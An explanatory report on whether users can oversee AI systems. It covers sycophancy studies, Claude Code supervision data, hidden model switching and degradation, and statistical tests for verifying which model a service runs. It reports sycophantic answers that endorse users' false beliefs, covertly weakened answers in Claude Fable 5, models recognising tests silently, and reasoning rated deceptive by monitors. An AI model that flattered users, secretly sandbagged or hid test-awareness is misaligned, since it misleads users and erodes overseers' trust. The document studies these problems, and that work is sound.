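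Users in these conversations usually asked Claude for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back on the answer. In the reality-distortion cases, many built on beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and few tested those beliefs against anything else. The most common mechanism of distortion was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Claude seldom invented facts outright. Users have little reason to look for mistakes in an answer that confirms what they already think.

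### How users rated those conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This was true for all three types of disempowerment potential.

Ratings dropped below average for value judgements and actions when users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Expressions of regret were one of the criteria for this group, which partly explains its low ratings. But people who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, had not discovered that anything was wrong and still rated their conversations above average.

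A company that looked only at user ratings would therefore learn about the regretted text messages but miss the false beliefs. The ratings are also limited because each applies to a whole conversation rather than a single answer, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, both overall and within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. People may have grown more comfortable discussing private troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have contributed, since fewer complaints about basic failures would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

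The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, and picked the answers the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

### From approving to interrupting

Coding agents leave a clearer record of supervision than chats do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can set it to approve all actions automatically.

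Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Taken alone, this looks like people growing careless. But interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working to the moment it stops.)

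Both changes make sense if users switch from one method of supervision to another. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent partway through. Neither method is better in itself, since a programmer can approve forty steps without reading any of them, and one who watches the agent and interrupts only twice may have caught both of its mistakes. Comparing the methods requires knowing what share of mistakes users catch under each, which counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure. Experiments on permission prompts, discussed later with human review, test part of this directly.

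Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, Claude itself attributed 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much. Other times, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or correct something rose with experience only from 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a more reserved conclusion than Anthropic did, that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

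Anthropic lists other reasons for caution. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The default settings push beginners towards approving each action, so some of the change may just reflect users learning about the other settings. And programmers can test their results before releasing them, which is harder in law or medicine.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use Claude Code that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start. A study would have to follow the same users over time to show that individuals change how they supervise it.

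Other figures in the study are harder to explain as a harmless change of method. On Anthropic's public API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both numbers are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Some decline is natural, since approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but it still means people are less involved in the work where mistakes are probably hardest to find. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the drop may reflect fewer errors rather than less vigilance.

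The independent *SWE-chat* data suggests that interruptions are only a small part of how programmers correct an agent. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they let the agent finish, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this at about the same rate when the agent wrote all the code. This is some evidence that users who delegate all the coding still pay attention, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

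### Do users know this about themselves?

Users could count how often they check an answer or approve a request unread, but few do, and their impressions of how often they do either may be wrong. The best-known evidence of such misjudgment comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, though it concerns speed rather than checking.

In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the developers believed AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson from the trial than "AI slows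 down developers".

The slowdown found in the first trial is now a dated result. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so both include no effect.

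METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either stayed out of the experiment or withheld tasks from it. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. It still doesn't trust developers' own estimates of that gain. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) again named people's difficulty with complex quantitative questions as the most severe problem with surveying them.

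There is reason to expect that users misjudge their own checking, though none of this shows it directly. A developer does each task once, with AI or without, so she can't compare her time with how long the task would have taken the other way. A programmer who turns on automatic approval sees a program that seems to work, but not the mistakes she would have caught by approving each step. But the company can compare thousands of sessions under each setting.

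Sometimes the product makes it harder for users to know how much they check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that when testers set Claude's permissions to "Needs approval", an automated reviewer sometimes approved actions without notifying them. In one case it allowed Claude to create an email draft. A user who had chosen that setting could sincerely but wrongly say that she reviews every action.

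### A company studying its own product

Anthropic chose the questions in its three studies, held the data, and used Claude models to rate the conversations. It had good reason to keep the raw text private, but as a result outsiders can't rate the same conversations again. Even small factual questions can be hard for them to settle. The Fluency Index dates its sample to January 2026 in the main text but to January 2025 in a footnote. The later date seems more likely, since Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, but only the company can confirm it.

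Anthropic has published some unflattering findings about how people use AI. Its study *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, and that such conversations were becoming more common among the rated ones. Two of the four researchers had affiliations outside the company, and the team released its classification prompts so that other providers could repeat the analysis. The paper is also listed among those of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Peer review can catch a weak method, but reviewers don't normally see the private conversations behind such a paper.

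The deeper problem is that readers see only the analyses a company decides to release and have no way to know about the others. They might suspect bias when a finding suits the company's interests. In the agent study, Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This may well be right, but it is also convenient for a company that sells agents, and it rests mainly on data that only Anthropic can inspect. Other developers disclose even less. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which documented 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

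Outside researchers can sometimes test a company's account against their own data. Anthropic reported that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and presented those pauses as an important form of oversight. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it. It asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their figure for the agent's pauses was so much lower than Anthropic's.

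The two findings could both be right, since the datasets cover different people and partly different months, and the researchers may have counted pauses differently. Anthropic also has far more data. For a later study of how expertise affects coding sessions, it analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. The independent collection is less than a twentieth of that size and includes only developers who chose to publish their logs. These developers may check the agent's work more carefully because they know strangers can read their sessions.

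## Can users tell which system answered them and whether it has changed?

Users can sometimes tell that an AI system has changed, but rarely what changed. If the model is closed, meaning the company doesn't let others download it, outsiders need the company's help to confirm which model wrote an answer.

This weakens one of the easiest ways to judge an answer, relying on past experience. Suppose the shop tenant checks the chatbot's summaries of three old leases clause by clause and finds them all complete, so she decides to trust its summary of the new lease. Her reasoning works only if the same system wrote all four summaries, and the company may have changed the system after the third.

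### What can change behind one name

A model's name most naturally refers to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A company can keep the name while training the weights further or changing something else that affects the answers.

A company can store a model's weights less precisely, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantized version needs less hardware. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) lists quantization among the changes that services may make to save money, possibly without telling users. The quantized model usually behaves much like the original, but not identically.

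The system prompt is text that the provider's software adds to the user's request. Adding an instruction to keep answers under 100 words could make a model leave out a lease's renewal clause, even though the model can read leases as well as before.

Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate work a model does before it answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, more effort generally gives better answers but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic chooses the default effort level.

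Stored context is what the software keeps from earlier in a session and sends to the model again with each new message. If the tenant mentioned at the start that she plans to leave in two years, and the software later drops that message, the model will stop taking it into account, even though she may still see the message on her screen.

The software may use routing, which means sending each request to one of several models. One product name can therefore cover models of different quality.

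Asking a model what it is gives users little reliable information. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several downloadable models identity questions, 500 times each. The answers named the model's family or developer, such as Gemma or Google DeepMind, but not its size or numerical precision. When the researchers asked directly for those details, less than 5% of the answers were correct, and many were refusals or made-up values. A model can report such facts only if its training or instructions include them.

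### What a reasoning summary leaves out

Many models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, note that AI services increasingly show users a summary of these steps instead of the full text. They give OpenAI's reasoning models and Google's Gemini as examples.

The full reasoning might include the line "clause 14 refers to a schedule that is missing, so assume no automatic renewal". A summary such as "reviewed the term, the rent and the repairs" would be true but would leave out that assumption, which is the one the tenant most needs to check. She also can't tell from a short summary how much work went into the answer. If separate software wrote the summary, even proof of which model produced the summary wouldn't show which model wrote the answer.

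Providers have a commercial reason for hiding the full text. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs, and worked steps make good training material. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's claims about its competitors, but any company that spends heavily on training has reason to worry about copying.

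According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company blocks requests to repeat Claude's reasoning word for word. Users can still ask Claude why it did something, but Claude writes its reply afterward, so the reply is a new explanation, not a record of the steps that led to the answer.

The full text might also help users less than they expect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on the new models' tests and safeguards, reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also reports that the model can recognise a test without mentioning this in its reasoning. A tenant who read every line could still miss something that influenced the answer.

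### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could move a ChatGPT user to a different model mid-conversation. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced by Willison, 2025, a programmer who blogs about AI). The system chose separately for each message, and the switch was temporary.

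OpenAI had a serious reason for doing this. In spring 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse destructive emotions. OpenAI said the new system sent sensitive messages to models designed to handle them with extra care. A person in a crisis may well be safer with a different model than the one they selected.

ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched models, The Decoder reported at the time. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user had to suspect a switch first. And because the system chose a model for each message, a neutral question such as "which model are you?" might go to the default model even if another model had written the previous answer.

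Users ran their own tests to find out what triggered the switch. One technical review suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. Users also identified a second model that seemed to handle requests about possibly illegal activity. These findings are plausible but incomplete, because users could see only their own traffic and had to guess the rule. Some critics objected less to the safety measure than to OpenAI's silence about when and why it applied, which they found patronising.

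Someone who had used GPT-4o every evening for months might have noticed that a reply sounded colder without knowing whether the cause was her own wording, an update, or chance variation between answers. If the reply had been labeled with the model and version, she could have seen immediately whether the system had changed.

### Claude Code's decline

In March and April 2026, programmers complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

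| Start | What Anthropic changed | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | It cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated this on every later turn | Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool | 10 April |
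| 16 April | It added length limits to the system prompt | The quality of the code fell | 20 April |

Each change had an ordinary purpose. High effort sometimes made Claude think so long that the program appeared frozen. Clearing old reasoning was meant to make idle sessions cheaper and quicker to resume. The length limits were a response to Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that wrote too much.

The pattern would have confused users. Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. For six days in mid-April, before the new system prompt arrived, none of the three affected anyone who had installed the fixes. Some programmers never triggered the bug because they didn't leave sessions idle. Anthropic said the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

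Users noticed the problem before Anthropic could reproduce it. The company started investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish users' reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially showed the faults. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions at the company. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause.

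This case partly reverses the information gap described so far, since the company had far more data but the users had the better evidence. Averages can hide a fault that hits a few people hard. Suppose that one session in ten sits idle for an hour, and that the bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 5% to 15%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, a change that would take about 8,100 checked outputs on each side to confirm, by the formula given earlier. A programmer who leaves a session open over lunch every day sees her failures triple. (These figures are invented, as Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.)

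The length limits in the system prompt posed the opposite problem, a small loss spread across many tasks. Anthropic had tested the limits for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, it is about one extra failure in 33 tasks, which no individual user could reliably distinguish from bad luck.

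Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes one such effort, an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes match hers. Her audit depended on detailed logs that Claude Code saves. The tenant has no equivalent record of how the chatbot worked on her lease.

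The three changes also differed in how openly Anthropic made them. It announced the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product and later added clearer notices, but most users kept the new default. Telling people about a change therefore doesn't guarantee that they will act on it, especially if they can't judge how much it will affect their work. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published test scores obtained with an older system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users.

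Other users reported that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. Anthropic's account doesn't address this. One user pointed out that a programmer watching the screen can correct a poor result, but in an automated process the problem may not surface until three tasks later.

Some users suspected that Anthropic's real motive was to cut costs. The company said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that clearing old reasoning was meant to help users. Outsiders cannot check which motive it had, and it may have had both, since reducing work for idle sessions saves the company money and uses less of the subscriber's allowance.

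### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced in its 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give less effective help with some requests without telling the user. This applied to requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing specialised AI chips or training infrastructure. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

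Fable 5 openly switched to a weaker model for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but its safeguards for advanced AI development would "not be visible to the user". The possible methods Anthropic listed were changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. The user would still have received an answer from Fable 5, under that name, but it would have been worse than the model could produce.

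Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The risk was therefore tiny for nearly everyone, but it may have been larger for the organisations concerned. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the altered answers, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of the answers they got. If they each sent ten times as much traffic as the average organisation, the share would be 3%. The company's figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

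The company gave a safety reason for the restriction itself, citing concern about speeding up developers who might build similarly powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also stop people willing to break those terms. It expected little effect on the model's behaviour outside this area, according to the longer excerpt thezvi reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

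Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several responses for Fortune:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
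- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for advanced AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried that medical research using AI would suffer too.

Most of these objections concern who may use the technology, and they would also apply to an open refusal. The secrecy also made outputs harder to check. A user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days trying to fix it, or conclude that her own idea was bad. A researcher comparing models could publish a wrong result. Once users know that some answers are secretly weakened, they have a reason to doubt any poor answer on a related subject.

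Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later statement that explained the original choice. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly and wrongly flag very few requests.

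That reasoning deserves some weight, because openness had a downside. Anthropic warned that users might now see more false positives, so some people with legitimate questions would lose access to Fable 5's best answers. But the argument mainly supports hiding how a safeguard detects a request. It is a much weaker reason to hide from an honest user that the safeguard has changed her answer, and Anthropic stopped hiding this after people objected.

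Anthropic's system card, as revised on 11 June, describes visible safeguards for the same category. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user saw which model had handled it. Through the API, a flagged request failed by default, and the developer's software received a reason.

Anthropic has kept this approach for newer models. According to its help page, when Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 falls back to a weaker model, a notice appears and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses instead. The safety checks also cover files, web results and stored memories, so a switch can be caused by something the user never typed, which they would have little chance of working out without the notice.

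A notice that a different model answered helps only if it reaches the person relying on the answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how professional testers had trouble telling Fable 5's answers from those of Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs. A colleague who receives only the finished document would see no sign of a switch.

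Fable 5's measured performance depended heavily on how its refusals were counted. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave it 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't reliably measure what users lost through diversion.

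### The allegation about Kimi

In September 2026, Anthropic accused a competitor, Moonshot AI, of a more complete substitution. It claimed that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Kimi, had sent some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's own. The claim appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

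Anthropic says it identified nearly 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot secretly routed to Claude, mainly to the Opus model, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Most accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Anthropic believes Moonshot also used the answers to train its own models, and it accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar practices. Moonshot declined to comment, NDTV Profit reported in *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale.

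The allegation remains disputed. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and holds the evidence. It is well placed to see requests arriving at its own service, but outsiders can't inspect the accounts or verify how it connected them to Moonshot.

Reports also differ on whether Moonshot told its users. NDTV Profit's article says that Moonshot diverted the requests without letting them know. But *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. The same report says the diversion lasted ten days, which works out to about 30,000 requests a day. Nobody has published what share of Kimi's traffic that was.

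If the allegation is true, the affected users may have received better answers than Kimi would have given, but they would have been misled about which system they were testing. Someone who checked twenty answers and decided that Kimi was reliable might have been testing Claude, and her conclusion would no longer hold once the diversion stopped.

They would also have sent their data to a company they hadn't chosen. 林 describes one example from Anthropic's report, in which an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working access credentials, which then reached Claude. The engineer thought Moonshot could read this material, but Anthropic could read it too.

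### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Outsiders can test some claims about which model a service runs without looking inside the service. They send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. A single pair of answers proves little, because a model picks each word or piece of a word partly at random and so usually gives different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore has to compare the two systems' distributions of answers, meaning which answers each one gives and how often.

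Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing. In their main simulations, they used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of each, up to 50 tokens long. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 answers on each side. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token.
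2. Average this count over pairs of answers from the service (A), pairs from the reference copy (B), and mixed pairs with one answer from each (C).
3. Calculate the distance A + B − 2C.
4. Shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

If the service and the reference copy run the same model, mixed pairs, with one answer from each, should match as often as pairs from the same source, so the distance should be close to zero. Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, while mixed pairs match at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and the shuffling shows whether a distance of 6 could easily arise by chance.

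With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, or about three detections in four, against models the researchers had quantized or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, but better at detecting when one model had been swapped for another. Even when the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, which makes detection harder, they caught every such swap except some within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

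They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 1% false-alarm rate they had set, they would expect less than one false alarm among 31 services. Each audit cost under a dollar. Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

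A failed test shows that something differs, but it doesn't prove that the provider cheated or that its answers are worse. The cause might be quantization, a watermark or a software mistake. In a coding test, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. The researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies they tested, whose services all passed. They say that he did the work in his Stanford role and that they shared nothing with the companies before publication. They released their code and data so that others can check.

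Later work suggests that subtle changes are harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues applied the same method to smaller models that had been quantized, meaning their weights had been rounded, it detected the change less than 20% of the time. They also trained software to distinguish the original models' answers from those of the quantized versions, and it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of software had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. A user who claims to recognise a model by its style might therefore be right about a complete swap, but would have little chance of noticing quantization.

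*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs only one answer from the service for each prompt. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt on the local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), and uses that copy to score every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. The tester then finds where the service's answer ranks among the local ones.

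If both systems run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the scale. If 30 fall in the most unexpected tenth, the service is almost certainly running something different. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues found that their test detected changes more reliably than Gao's when both used the same number of requests to the service. This was true in every setting they tried, including quantization, further training, hidden instructions and complete replacement of the model. However, their test requires a local copy of the model that reports the probability of each token, while Gao's can work from text alone.

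### Why closed models resist verification

Both tests need something trustworthy to compare the service with. Anyone with enough hardware can run Llama, because Meta publishes its weights. Only Anthropic and its chosen partners can run Claude, so an outsider who suspects that a service labelled "Claude" is running a version with rounded weights has no original to compare it with. However many answers she collects from Anthropic's own service, she can't tell from them whether that service is running the original either.

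Some services reveal extra information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, which allows stronger checks than text alone. When Cai's team surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at a time, and Anthropic gave none. Even with these probabilities, users need a reference to compare them against before they can confirm which model answered.

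Gao and colleagues suggest that outsiders can instead compare a closed service's current answers with its earlier ones. For example, a user could save a few hundred answers now, send the same prompts next month, and use the same test to compare the two sets. This can show that the service has changed, but not which model it is running or whether the new answers are better. It also works only for people who collected answers before the change.

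Such a test could have missed all three cases. Claude Code's faults came from the software around the model and didn't affect Anthropic's API, so a test of the API would have found nothing while programmers were complaining. ChatGPT's safety routing and Fable 5's hidden limits depended on the subject of the request, so a set of encyclopedia extracts would probably not have triggered either. The tests also work best when the tester can set the randomness and start from a clean context, but the tenant has little or no control over these in her chat window.

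Stronger verification requires the provider to take part. Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose one method, in which a trusted auditor prepares a hidden statistical mark for each model and the provider includes it in the model's reasoning summaries. The auditor could then check whether a summary fits the model the provider named, without seeing the provider's internal records. In their experiments, this reliably detected swaps between model families and sizes. They note, however, that the method verifies only the summary unless the provider also links the summary to the answer.

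For many purposes, a user needs to know whether a service still does her job well, whatever model it runs. The owner of the property website from earlier could keep 50 leases whose renewal clauses a lawyer has already marked, and run them through the service every month. This test requires no reference copy and would catch the faults that matter most to the website's customers. A sudden drop from 48 clauses found to 35 would give the owner reason to investigate, but a drop to 47 could be a slight decline or chance.

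## Why do users miss errors in the answers they read?

Users miss some errors because they don't check the answer, and others because they check but don't recognise the error. Not checking can be sensible, since checking takes time and most answers are right.

### When checking pays

A user should check an answer when

d × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer contains an error, L is the loss if the error gets through, d is the chance that checking finds it, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss a check prevents.

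Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI to sort invoices into tax categories. A wrong category costs her $500 to fix later, checking an answer takes $5 of her time, and a check catches 60% of errors. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 0.6 × 0.02 × $500 = $6, which is more than it costs. At an error rate of 1%, it prevents only $3 and isn't worth doing. The break-even error rate is c/(d × L) = $5/(0.6 × $500), or about 1.7%.

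If 1% of answers contain errors, and checking 100 answers would cost a user $500 but save her $300 on average, she does better by not checking. A missed error therefore doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

The rule also means that more errors can get through when the AI improves. Say the provider cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% and the bookkeeper stops checking. When she checked, she missed 40% of the errors, so 0.8% of the answers were still wrong when they reached her books. Now that she doesn't check, 1% are wrong. She is still better off, because her average cost per answer, including checks and losses, falls from $9 to $5. But if the errors hurt her clients instead of her, the clients are slightly worse off with the better AI.

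The tenant with the lease has more at stake. If an unwanted renewal would cost her $20,000 and reading the lease takes $90 of her time, a 60% chance of finding an omission makes reading worthwhile whenever the risk of one is above 0.75%. (All these figures are invented.)

Both women have to guess p. If the bookkeeper thinks it is 1% when it is 2%, she skips checks that would have saved money. If she makes the opposite mistake, she loses $2 on every check. And if she misjudges which invoices the AI is more likely to get wrong, she checks the wrong ones.

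### What providers know about the chance of error

A provider can estimate p by having another model look for mistakes in answers to requests like those it receives every day. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results for two versions of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and two older models.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major wrong claim |
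|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The average answer from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims, which works out to about one wrong claim for every three answers. Fewer than one answer in twenty contained a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor, or several must have fallen in the same answer. A wrong date might be trivial in a chat about history but very serious in a summary of a notice period, so a user's p depends on what she needs the answer for.

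OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers had no errors when the model could search the web, and 88.0% when it couldn't. That is an error in about one answer in 16 with search and one in eight without. Both error rates are well above the bookkeeper's break-even point, and OpenAI advised users to double-check anything critical. The rates may have been higher for ordinary users, since OpenAI ran these tests at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models it used to look for errors can make mistakes.

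The same model's system card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including legal and financial questions. If that rate is per claim, an answer with eight claims could still contain a mistake up to 8% of the time, but if it is per answer, the bookkeeper can stop checking. Neither measure would reassure the tenant much, because the test looked for factual errors, and a summary that leaves out her renewal clause may contain no false statements.

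OpenAI also has evidence from the model's hidden reasoning. It used monitors to check that reasoning in large samples of pre-release test traffic, and they rated GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Among other behaviours, the monitors checked for final answers that sounded more confident than the reasoning behind them. OpenAI can detect this mismatch, but users can't because they see only the answer.

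OpenAI's more recent system cards are less useful for estimating p. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, and warns that the rates on those prompts don't reflect ordinary use. The bookkeeper can't use a relative improvement alone to decide whether to check. A 60% cut from 5% leaves an error rate of 2%, which is above her break-even point, but the same cut from 2% leaves 0.8%, which is below it.

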